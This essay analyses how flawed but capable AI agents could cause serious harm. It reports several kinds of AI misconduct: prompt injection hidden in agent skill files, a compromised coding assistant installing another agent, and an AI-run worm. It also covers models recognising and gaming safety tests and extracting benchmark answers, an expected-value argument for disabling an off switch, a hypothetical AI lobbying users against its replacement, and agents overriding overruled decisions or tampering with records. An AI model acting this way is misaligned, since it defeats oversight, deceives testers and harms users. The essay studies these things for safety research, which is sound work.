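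McCluskey imagines the AI as a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. It might be very good at manipulating public opinion, where feedback is quick, but bad at war, where it can't easily test its ideas. The attempt might only give people a useful fright. It might also set progress back by a century, or leave the Earth lifeless, perhaps because the AI wins and then can't maintain the technology it runs on. McCluskey's gut feeling was that something like this had over a 10% chance of happening. The evidence is thin. It is mostly the observation that capable people often misjudge their own chances, and the post includes no measurements of how well AI systems judge theirs.

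yrimon's *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* gives a different reason for acting too early. An AGI that can't yet ensure that its successor will share its goals has reason to fear being replaced. It might therefore try something desperate to prevent the replacement, even knowing that the attempt will probably fail. The post imagines a model that urges all of its users to lobby politicians against the release of the next version. This requires an AI with lasting goals that all its copies share, which the post itself doesn't expect to arrive quickly. A commenter also doubted that an AI would hold back from improving itself merely because it was unsure of keeping its goals.

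Other writers have put more weight on human incompetence. Most takeover stories give the AI brilliant plans because they assume its opponents are reasonably competent. If companies ignore obvious precautions and governments respond slowly, a system only slightly better than people at some dangerous kind of work might be able to take over. It could make mistakes and leave evidence in public and still meet no effective resistance. But human incompetence can also hurt the AI, because it needs working data centres and human helpers, and a badly run world might not keep supplying them.

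Matthew Honnibal's essay *The Looming AI Clownpocalypse* describes a catastrophe that doesn't require AGI. A "clownpocalypse", as AI Minor News Flash's *Are AI Agents Leading Us to a 'Foolish Apocalypse'?* (2026) summarises it, is a security catastrophe that results from a series of foolish, avoidable mistakes. One example involves "skills", text files that teach an agent how to do something. An attacker can put commands in a comment that the agent will read but a person viewing the formatted page won't see. Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated this with a skill called "What Would Elon Do" and pushed it to the top of a marketplace. The weakness went unfixed for weeks.

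A real attack soon showed how far such gullibility can spread. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes how an attacker compromised Cline, a coding assistant, so that it installed another agent, OpenClaw, with full access to the user's machine. OpenClaw reached about 4,000 users' machines before anyone noticed. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a description of the problem as a "confused deputy", because the developer trusts Cline, and Cline passes that authority on to an agent the developer never chose. This was misuse, since a human attacker intended it, but it worked because the software could do a lot on users' machines and was very poor at telling whose instructions to follow.

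Lemmer-Webber expected a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, to come next. By August, the newsletter Import AI (2026) was discussing research on a worm run by an AI agent. A full attack succeeded only about 37% of the time, and individual attempts to break into a machine often failed, but the worm as a whole was resilient. If five full attacks were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%.

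Bugs protect people from plans that fail if discovered and that need many unfamiliar steps to go right the first time, as a takeover probably would. They give much less protection against harm that takes few steps or that an agent can easily attempt again and again, which probably includes a computer worm. The optimists' argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a half-baked system would conquer the world, but the scenario requires only serious and irreversible harm.

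The effect of a bug also depends on where it is. Errors in carrying out a harmful plan tend to make it fail, but the agent may attempt the plan in the first place because of an error in deciding whether to act.

### An illustration of overconfidence

A small calculation makes this second kind of error clearer. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent can take some drastic action. It gains *G* if the action succeeds, loses *L* if it fails, and gets nothing if it refrains. If it estimates the chance of success at *p*, the action is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero when

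*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 1 and *L* is 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. An agent that puts its chance of success at 0.85 will act, because it expects to gain 0.25 on average. If the true chance is 0.05, it will lose 3.75 on average and fail 19 times out of 20, and other people will suffer any damage the failed attempts do to them. A well-calibrated agent with the same skills, one whose estimates match the real odds, would put its chance at 0.05 and not act.

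A few overconfident systems are enough to create a risk of harm. If 19 out of 20 systems correctly estimate their chance of success at 0.05 and one estimates it at 0.85, the average estimate is only 0.09. That is far below the threshold for acting, but the overconfident system still acts. This is a simple version of McCluskey's argument, and it means testing a typical system could give false comfort.

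Good calibration doesn't solve the problem in *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, because the agent also loses something by waiting. If that loss is 3.5, the chance of success it needs before acting falls to (4 − 3.5)/5, or 0.1. An agent that correctly estimates its chance at 0.15 will then act, although it knows it will probably fail.

An agent can also be wrong about *L*. If it concludes that a target is only a simulation, it may treat failure as having no consequences. The threshold then drops to zero, so any chance of success is enough for it to act. This resembles the misjudged targets of 2026 more closely than McCluskey's scenario does, since the agents in those cases were capable of breaking in but were mistaken about what was real.

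Real agents may not weigh gains and losses in this way, and nobody knows what values of *G* and *L* would describe them. But the calculation shows that a system can become more skilled without becoming safer. If the overconfident agent's true chance of success rises from 0.05 to 0.5, it still acts, and it succeeds ten times as often.

### Won't flawed systems fail early and get fixed?

Most bugs in ordinary software cause small, visible failures, and programmers fix them long before they do much harm. The optimists' two thresholds are a version of the same idea. An agent that regularly deleted files by mistake would soon lose its customers.

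Rare failures are harder to rule out by testing. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a disaster, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as about 0.3%, since at that rate there is roughly a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 tasks. If customers give it a million tasks, there could be about 3,000 disasters. More tests without a disaster would lower this upper limit, but only for situations like those in the tests.

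People also change what they ask of a system as it improves. Metavert notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap between them isn't closing. If people give each new model the longest tasks it can complete four times out of five, the models will keep failing one time in five, and the failed tasks will keep getting longer.

Fixing visible faults can also remove a warning. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A developer who doesn't understand why a fault disappeared can't easily tell whether it was fixed or the model is hiding it.

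### Is "half-baked" still the right word?

"Half-baked" is a misleading word for a system that can solve Navier–Stokes. It suggests a feeble system that barely works, which leads readers to underestimate the danger. Some older arguments are dated because they assume similarly limited systems. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* describes the AI of its day as bad at long, complicated tasks and therefore not yet threatening, which is no longer true of the best agents.

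"Half-baked" still fits in the sense that some abilities are well developed and others are not. Getting better at mathematics or hacking does not by itself fill the gaps in a system's judgement, and it makes those gaps more harmful. The label would stop fitting if judgement caught up. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar in a single year suggests that this could happen quite quickly for research taste, but there is no comparable trend data for knowing when to stop.

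## What "self-aware" can mean and what tests have found

The third premise is that an AI system can become aware of itself and its situation in a way that affects its choices. Whether this has already happened depends on what "aware" means. People use "self-aware" for at least five things, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

### Five meanings of one word

| Meaning | Definition | Something that has only this |
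|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal consciousness | Having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system | A newborn baby feeling warm |
| Self-recognition | Telling oneself, or one's own work, apart from others | A program that hides a pattern in every text it produces and can later check a text for that pattern |
| Introspection | Accurately reporting one's own internal states, because of those states | A car whose dashboard shows the engine temperature |
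| Situational awareness | Usable knowledge of what one is and of the circumstances one is in | A simple chatbot that answers questions using the name, maker and date in its instructions |
| Evaluation awareness | The ability to tell that one is being tested | A filter that has learned to tell exam questions from customers' questions |

The last four are not mysterious, at least in these simple forms, and nobody thinks a dashboard has an inner life. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines awareness as a system's functional capacity to represent and reason about its own states, abilities and surroundings. The paper distinguishes this from consciousness and recommends studying awareness because researchers can measure it.

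Evaluation awareness is usually a special case of situational awareness. It deserves its own name because it directly affects how reliable a safety test is.

### The dispute over consciousness

Asking a model whether it is conscious reveals very little, because its training text is full of people saying that they are. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) instead uses several scientific theories of consciousness to derive 14 "indicator properties" that a conscious system should have if those theories are right. For example, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so one indicator is a workspace that makes its contents available to the whole system. The more indicators a system has, the stronger a candidate it is for consciousness. The paper found no strong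 candidates among the systems of 2023, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

This method assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever they run on. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that, and thinks consciousness may depend on being alive. If so, a machine could have all 14 properties and feel nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers is more open to the computational view. In 2023 he estimated a chance of under 10% that the language models of the time were conscious, and of 25% or more that their successors would be conscious within a decade. Li and colleagues consider the question scientifically unresolved. The tests described below cannot settle it, because a system that feels nothing could pass them all.

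### Self-knowledge or fluent talk?

Much of the text that language models learn from describes the writers' own thoughts and feelings, so the models can produce fluent descriptions of themselves whether or not those descriptions match anything inside them.

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan give two examples in *Does it make sense to speak of introspection in large language models?* (2025). A model that describes how it composed a poem is probably imitating the way human poets describe their process. A model that correctly works out its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, is more plausibly introspecting, because the setting helps cause the answer. Even this is debatable, since anyone who read the same erratic text could also guess that the temperature was high.

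A good test of self-knowledge therefore needs a question whose answer is not in the training text and that an outsider with the same information could not answer equally well.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2024, only partly meets this standard and is now mostly of historical interest. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some questions ask a model for facts about itself, while others ask it to recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour or say whether a passage comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. General knowledge only partly predicted the scores, so the dataset seems to measure something else as well. But a model can answer many of the factual questions without examining itself, because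 its developers told it the answers.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained both models on the same record of the first model's behaviour to predict features of its answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. The first model's predictions were more accurate. When they changed its behaviour with further training, its predictions changed too.

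This suggests that the model had some access to itself that the record didn't provide. But it may simply have predicted its answer to a question by working out the answer and reporting on that, which an outsider that works differently can't do as well. The method also worked only on fairly simple tasks.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues tested whether models could describe habits they had learned in training. The researchers further trained GPT-4o on examples of a single habit, such as always taking the riskier option or writing code with security holes. None of the examples described the habit. When asked about itself, the risk-taking model used words like "bold", and the model trained on insecure code described its code as insecure. Some models could also report that they had a backdoor, a hidden habit that appears only when the prompt contains a particular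 trigger, although they usually couldn't identify the trigger.

These models can't have been repeating a description of the habit, because the training examples contained none. But they may not have been examining themselves either. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity could reproduce nearly all of the effect. If that pattern just represents risk, it could make the model more likely to choose risky options and, separately, to use the word "bold". Betley and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because models they trained to act differently in different personas could describe each persona's habits without mixing them up.

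### Planting a concept

Researchers at Anthropic went further by altering a model's internal activity themselves, so that they knew what a correct report would be. Lindsey described the experiments in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025). The main one has three steps:

1. Record the model's internal activity while it reads text with some distinctive feature, such as being all in capital letters, and subtract its activity on the same text without that feature. The difference is a pattern that stands for the concept.
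2. Add the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation.
3. Having told the model that researchers may plant thoughts in it, ask whether it notices one and what the thought is about.

When Lindsey planted the pattern for capital letters in Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. Across many concepts, it detected and correctly named the planted one in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported a planted thought.

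A model with a planted concept tends to start writing about it, and could then discover the concept by reading its own text, as an outsider could. In the successful trials, however, the model had not yet written anything about the concept when it reported that something was there, so the report must have come from its internal activity.

Another of these experiments shows that accurate and invented reports can easily mix. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity from before the answer, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it.

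Replications have supported the main result but made it look less impressive. Hahami, Jain and Sinha, in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), got the same 20% success rate with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. But its performance fell sharply when they changed the question slightly, for instance by asking it to pick the planted concept from a list. The model was much better at judging how strongly they had planted the concept, choosing the right one of four levels up to 70% of the time, against 25% by chance.

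In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment on large open models and came to a similar conclusion. The models could often detect that something unusual had happened without being able to identify it, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". This still counts as introspection, because an internal state causes a correct report, but it is far from being able to explain why the model deleted a file. All of these studies also concern a very artificial situation, since nobody plants concepts in an agent at work.

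### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is much better established, and it has grown quickly. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, he traced the first unprompted cases to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which remarked on being tested perhaps 1 or 2% of the time. He also reported a later figure of 20.6%.

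Some models have not only remarked that they were being tested but also acted on it. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in some cases recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model could have recognised fewer tests or only mentioned them less, since models do sometimes recognise tests without saying so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of tests, "including silently", and OpenAI found more signs of awareness in its successor,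 GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic now looks inside the model as well. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains the method it used on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated safety audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. (This has nothing to do with the 43% for GPT-5.5, which counts spoken remarks.)

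cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a fair criticism. A model that recognises every test and behaves the same anyway would be no problem at all for testers, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude do ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being observed.

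Two experiments from November 2026 measured the effect on behaviour, and their results at first appear to disagree. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test that offers the model an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

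Fable 5.2 also looked honest across peralice's wider set of honeypots, with an average cheating rate of about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But outside the honeypots, it seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. If the findings hold up, the honeypot scores alone would have been badly misleading about the model.

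Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI, on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what one would expect if models tried to behave well for tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

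These findings may be more consistent than they seem. The line that peralice added revealed both that the model was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. On this reading, a model's awareness of a test doesn't have much effect unless the model also knows what the testers are looking for. Hsu and Arnesen found the worst gaps in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose.

### Does it arrive all at once?

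The evidence doesn't support the idea, familiar from films, that a computer becomes self-aware in a single moment. *Self-Awareness*, a July 2022 proposal for tests by someone at OpenAI, distinguishes self-knowledge, self-location (roughly, a model's knowledge of where and when it is) and introspection, and holds that each comes in degrees. The speaker in *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* compares situational awareness to arithmetic. Early language models knew particular sums that were common in their training data, and larger ones gradually became better at working out new sums, with no single point at which models acquired arithmetic.

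Different kinds of awareness also develop unevenly, in both AI models and animals. Llama 3.1 8B can judge the strength of a planted concept but can't pick the concept from a list. Li and colleagues describe pigeons that look for extra information when a task is hard, which suggests that they keep track of what they know. But researchers have credited only a few animals, such as elephants and magpies, with recognising themselves in a mirror, and pigeons are not among them.

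Self-awareness that grows gradually can still have sudden effects. Anthropic's internal measure of evaluation awareness rose moderately from earlier models to Mythos 5.2. In peralice's honeypot, the effect of the added line rose from 4 to 27 percentage points between one version of Fable and the next. The two measures cover different models and behaviours, so they don't form a single trend. But a skill can improve for a long time without changing what a system does, as in the small networks that learned addition long before their test scores showed it. A developer who waits for a system to become obviously self-aware could easily miss the point at which a particular test stops working.

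### The Personal Statement and the best reply to it

In September 2026 an OpenAI researcher with over 15 years' experience in AI published a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, which argues that this point may already be near for safety tests in general. Its first premise, which is empirical, is that models, and groups of models working together, develop unintended goals during training and often do extreme things to achieve them. Its second, which is logical, is that being able to overpower humanity would give a model many new and undesirable ways to achieve its goals. It concludes that nobody should be confident that a powerful model would stay within its intended limits once it realised that people could no longer constrain it.

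The researcher's main point is that testing models will stop giving reliable answers. The researcher says models will read the safety protocols and the code they run in, and will have a very good idea of what they can get away with. They will recognise honeypots and behave well in them. Developers will invent measures of alignment, and scores will rise as they do on every other benchmark. The models will also argue eloquently that people should trust them. There may be plenty of future evidence against the first premise, but "we may already be at the highest capability level" at which anyone can trust such evidence.

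A calculation with invented numbers shows how awareness weakens a test. Suppose a developer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model passes 99% of the time. If an unsafe model passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.20), or about 83%. If the unsafe model recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises it only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%, barely above the initial 50%. Running 100 similar tests wouldn't help much, because a model that recognises one of them will probably recognise the others.

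Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but the best material for one comes from the researcher's own company, OpenAI. Hsu and Arnesen's results show that awareness of a test doesn't necessarily make a model look safer, and that developers can measure the gap between tests and real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a way to make tests more like real use. Models identify the setting as an evaluation about as often in these simulations as in real use, which is not true of traditional tests. In 8 of 11 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour had changed a lot since the previous model, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did.

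OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds that the company monitors models during training and deployment and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. Interpretability tools sometimes reveal that a model has recognised a test without saying so, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6. Models can also misjudge their situation, as some agents did in 2026 when they mistook real systems for simulated ones.

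These methods can still teach developers a lot about how a model will behave in ordinary use. They help much less with the researcher's central worry that future experiments will teach people almost nothing more about how models would behave if humans could not constrain them at all. Real use contains no examples of that situation, so neither comparing a test with real use nor simulating real use can show what the model would do. Hsu and Arnesen's result could even support the *Personal Statement*, because if knowing a test's true purpose improves a model's score, models that get better at guessing the purpose will look safer even though they are not.

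Whether the worry is justified therefore depends largely on the first premise, about unintended goals, and on whether researchers can read a model's aims from its internal activity. The *Personal Statement* bases the first premise partly on the agent attacks of 2026. Those attacks show that models can pursue aims nobody gave them, but the models involved were still mostly under human control, so the attacks are indirect evidence of what an unconstrained model would do.

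## Whether an AI must be self-aware to do harm

One can test how much the scenario depends on premise 3 by removing each kind of self-awareness and asking whether the harmful decision would still happen.

### A worm, a chess program and an agent with an off switch

In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer spread across the internet. The program was 376 bytes, about the length of 60 English words. It picked internet addresses at random and sent a copy of itself to each one. Whenever a copy reached a machine with a certain flaw in its database software, that machine began doing the same. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes Slammer had reached roughly 90% of the machines it could infect. Cash machines stopped working and airlines cancelled flights.

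The Slammer worm did fast, widespread damage with no model of itself and no way to detect whether a machine already had a copy, so such damage doesn't require self-awareness. But Slammer did the same thing every time, so it never chose between actions in any meaningful sense, and its author made the harmful decision.

A chess program selects its actions by comparing possible moves and the opponent's likely replies, then playing the move that leads to the best position. This lets it win against an opponent who is trying to stop it. Yet it represents only the chess game and has no representation of itself as a program running on a computer, so it does nothing if someone reaches for the power cable.

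Chess programs are harmless because their moves have little effect outside the game. If the moves were commands to a country's power stations, a program maximising a badly chosen score could black out a city. It could also outmanoeuvre the engineers, as long as its model included what they might do. This is enough for premise 4 and requires no self-knowledge. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defends a similar claim about a more extreme case. It holds that the standard argument for an existential threat from superintelligent AI needs only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding the means to a given end.

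Self-knowledge starts to matter when an agent knows that people can switch it off. Suppose finishing its task is worth 1 to the agent, and there is a chance *q* that someone will switch it off first. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 1 − *q* on average. If the effort of disabling the switch reduces the value by *c*, disabling it is worth 1 − *c*, so the agent does better by disabling it whenever *q* is greater than *c*. With invented values of 0.1 for *q* and 0.02 for *c*, disabling the switch is worth 0.98 and leaving it alone is worth 0.90. An agent that doesn't know about the switch in effect treats *q* as zero and has no reason to disable it.

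Self-preservation takes less self-awareness than it seems to. Suppose an agent runs as process 4312 and learns that a report won't get finished if that process stops. It might protect the process just as it would protect a database that the report relies on, without recognising that the process is itself.

### Why consciousness may be irrelevant

None of these cases depends on whether the machine has experiences. In the 2023 Scientific American opinion essay *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*, the consciousness researcher Tamlyn Hunt points out that a nuclear bomb can kill millions of people without being conscious, and argues that AI could too. This is true, but a bomb is more like Slammer than like an agent, because a person decides to use it. Hunt also assumes a superintelligent system that has foreseen every attempt to switch it off, which goes far beyond the half-baked scenario.

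*AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) argues that existential risk rises with intelligence alone. The paper defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments and treats it as separate from consciousness. It considers only phenomenal consciousness and sets self-monitoring aside. VanRullen imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI conscious without changing its intelligence, and concludes that this would produce only a conscious dumb AI. He compares the intelligence of current systems to that of a cockroach, a mouse or perhaps a parrot, though he admits that the analogy is deceptive.

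The cockroach comparison looks odd now that AI agents have solved Navier–Stokes, but the argument doesn't depend on it. VanRullen quotes a better version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy humanity, learning that running it will also create a conscious machine doesn't change your prediction.

The weak point is the assumption that consciousness would change nothing else. VanRullen discusses several changes it might bring. A conscious AI might feel empathy for people and so be safer, although humans are conscious and have created most existential threats so far. A conscious AI that people mistreated might turn against them. Or some advanced abilities might be impossible without consciousness, in which case companies pursuing them would build conscious systems, deliberately or not.

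That last possibility could matter a lot for superintelligence, but it matters less here. Present systems can already do real damage, so the half-baked scenario doesn't require any abilities they still lack.

### Hinton's view that AI is already conscious

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, thinks that AI systems are conscious now. *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an October interview with The Telegraph in which Hinton said that people must make AI systems care about them, or "we're toast". His evidence that AI is conscious was a paper showing that it behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. He said this makes it aware of the test, and that "being conscious and being aware are pretty much the same thing."

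Hinton had made the same argument in June in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, which also gives the critics' reply that a model can recognise a test without experiencing anything. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, considers AI consciousness an illusion, according to *“AI教父”辛顿再抛悲观论* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The critics are right that evaluation awareness and phenomenal consciousness are different concepts, but Hinton's position rests on a view of the mind, not simply a confusion of the two. In the June interview, excerpted in 听雨's *Hinton吹哨了* (2026), he rejects the idea that each person has an "inner theatre" where events play out for that person alone. He thinks this picture is as wrong as the belief that God created humans. If there is no inner theatre, being conscious of a test may be nothing more than the kind of awareness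 that researchers can detect.

If Hinton is right, it would matter greatly for how people should treat AI systems, and he argues that giving them fewer rights than humans would be hypocritical. But it wouldn't change any prediction about what they will do, because a model's ability to recognise tests already explains why it behaves differently when tested.

Hinton doesn't seem to regard consciousness as a sign of doom either. That same week, he put the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1% in an interview with Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. The nearer dangers he described to The Telegraph were viruses made by AI and cyberattacks by swarms of agents, both of which an unconscious system could produce.

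### Does an off switch create a will to live?

Another of Hinton's claims bears more directly on premise 3. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, reports his claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The same reasoning appears in the off-switch calculation and in Krakovna's point about self-protection, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies it to the paperclip maximizer.

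The essay argues that such stories reveal more about people than about language models. One example is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and lied about having a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track of the task. Quanta Magazine found similarly forceful instructions behind Hinton's story about a chatbot that copied itself to avoid being replaced. The essay suggests that companies may not mind such stories because they make the products sound powerful.

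These corrections are fair, and anyone who retells the captcha story should include the prompt. They don't settle whether Hinton's reasoning is sound.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagreed, telling Quanta Magazine that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate the world's resources or make sure that nobody can interfere. That is true, and the calculation can account for it. If the agent also values people's ability to stop it, disabling the switch carries a penalty. With the numbers above, any penalty over 0.08 is enough to make the agent leave the switch alone. Hinton's conclusion therefore follows for an agent that values only its task, while Mitchell's follows for one that values enough other things. Experiments are needed to determine which of these a given model resembles.

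Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, objects that self-preservation can't be a mere subgoal. On his view, a system cares about its survival only if it is organised like a living body, with parts that depend on one another and would fall apart if the system didn't keep acting to maintain them. A chatbot isn't organised this way, since nothing happens to it if it gives a bad answer.

Di Paolo may well be right about caring, but an agent could guard its own process without caring about it, just as a chess program guards its queen but gives it up when a sacrifice helps to win. This would be much weaker than an animal's drive to survive, because the agent would accept being switched off whenever that served the task, but it could still be enough to make the agent disable its off switch.

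Quanta Magazine concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI systems will develop a will to live and destroy people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell them to. Mitchell concedes, however, that if people give these systems access to their bank accounts, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing", which is more important for the half-baked scenario.

### Copies, tests and mistaken surroundings

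A self-model could also help a system recognise copies of itself. Developers often run many copies of one model and use some to check the work of others. If a copy recognised work from its own model and approved it too readily, the check would be weaker. Copies might also coordinate without communicating, because each could predict the others' actions by working out what it would do itself. This is plausible, but more speculative than the off-switch argument.

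Recognising copies can also prevent harm. In 1988 the student Robert Morris released a worm that checked whether a machine was already running a copy. He worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he programmed it to keep running anyway one time in seven. Copies piled up on the same machines and made them extremely slow. The worm would have done far less damage if it had always stopped on finding a copy.

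The ability to notice tests is probably the most important part of a self-model at present. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even an unconscious system could be dangerous if it can tell when people are overseeing it and adapt its behaviour. This ability helps a system that already has a harmful tendency pass tests that would otherwise have revealed it, but doesn't create the tendency. The harm may come months later, in a situation where the system's knowledge of itself makes no difference.

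Too little awareness can be just as dangerous. In 2026, Claude models mistook real targets for simulated ones, and a more accurate picture of their surroundings might well have stopped them. Better introspection could also help if it made agents less overconfident. Developers therefore can't make a system safe just by keeping it ignorant of itself, even though that would make their tests more reliable.

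### The danger of obedient systems

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that the debate over consciousness distracts people from the more urgent danger of AI that does exactly what they ask. It compares such systems to a fairy-tale genie who grants a wish as worded and ignores what the person meant. Its examples include the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour.

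Brookings blames trading algorithms that were optimising for speed and profit. The official inquiry gave a fuller explanation. An investment fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a rate that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The program followed its instructions correctly and, like Slammer, had no self-awareness.

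Some of the danger comes from systems that are not obedient, though. Brookings says that current AI systems pursue the goals people give them, but the agents that breached Hugging Face in 2026 were pursuing aims nobody had given them. Harm from obedience may well be more common, since it can happen whenever an instruction is flawed. But a truly obedient system stops when someone tells it to. That is a great advantage if people notice the problem in time, and Wiener's worry about the bottle factory was that they might not.

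### Which version of premise 3 the scenario needs

The half-baked scenario does not require the system to be self-aware (premise 3). An agent with real skills, poor judgement and access to important systems could make a seriously harmful decision with no more self-awareness than a chess program. Its developers might not understand why until it was too late.

The scenario would be less threatening without self-awareness, because people could more easily catch the problem in testing and stop the system later. Network operators contained the Slammer worm by blocking the kind of traffic it used, and the worm kept sending the same message. A system that knew how people could stop it might plan ways to prevent that.

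The version of premise 3 that strengthens the argument is therefore quite modest: a system can gain usable knowledge of its situation, including when people are testing it and how they could stop it, and this knowledge can change what it does. The part about tests already has some support. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less in the honeypot once it had been told about the benchmark. Neither kind of knowledge gives a system a harmful aim, so premise 4 needs separate evidence.

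## How a system comes to make harmful decisions

The fourth premise is that an AI system can make harmful decisions that nobody intended. Controlled experiments are a good way to test this, because researchers can change one thing at a time and see whether the decision changes. But the same behaviour can have several explanations. A model that sabotages its own shutdown might have a lasting aim of staying on, might be acting out a role, or might have misread its instructions.

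### Autonomy granted and autonomy taken

People grant an agent autonomy when they let it act without their approval at each step, as with the Anthropic agent that runs a small shop in an office. An agent takes autonomy when it does something people haven't authorised, such as overriding one of their decisions.

An agent can exceed its authority using only the access its job requires. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents working in simulated companies. In one simulation, a research team let the agent edit code and run experiments because its job required both. When the project lead overruled the agent's objections to an experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often changed the experiment anyway, without authorization and without telling anyone.

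An agent can also do harm while staying within its permissions. In another simulation, the founder of a startup that was closing down asked an agent to alter records in a way that hid a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. This is closer to misuse than to the half-baked scenario, since the founder wanted the harm. Limiting an agent's permissions helps in both cases, but better instructions help only if the agent follows them.

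### Four routes to an unwanted decision

The most familiar cause of harmful decisions is a score that rewards the wrong thing. If a company scores a support agent by how many complaints it closes each day, the agent can get a perfect score by closing them all without reading them. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar when it extracted the expected answers in METR's tests.

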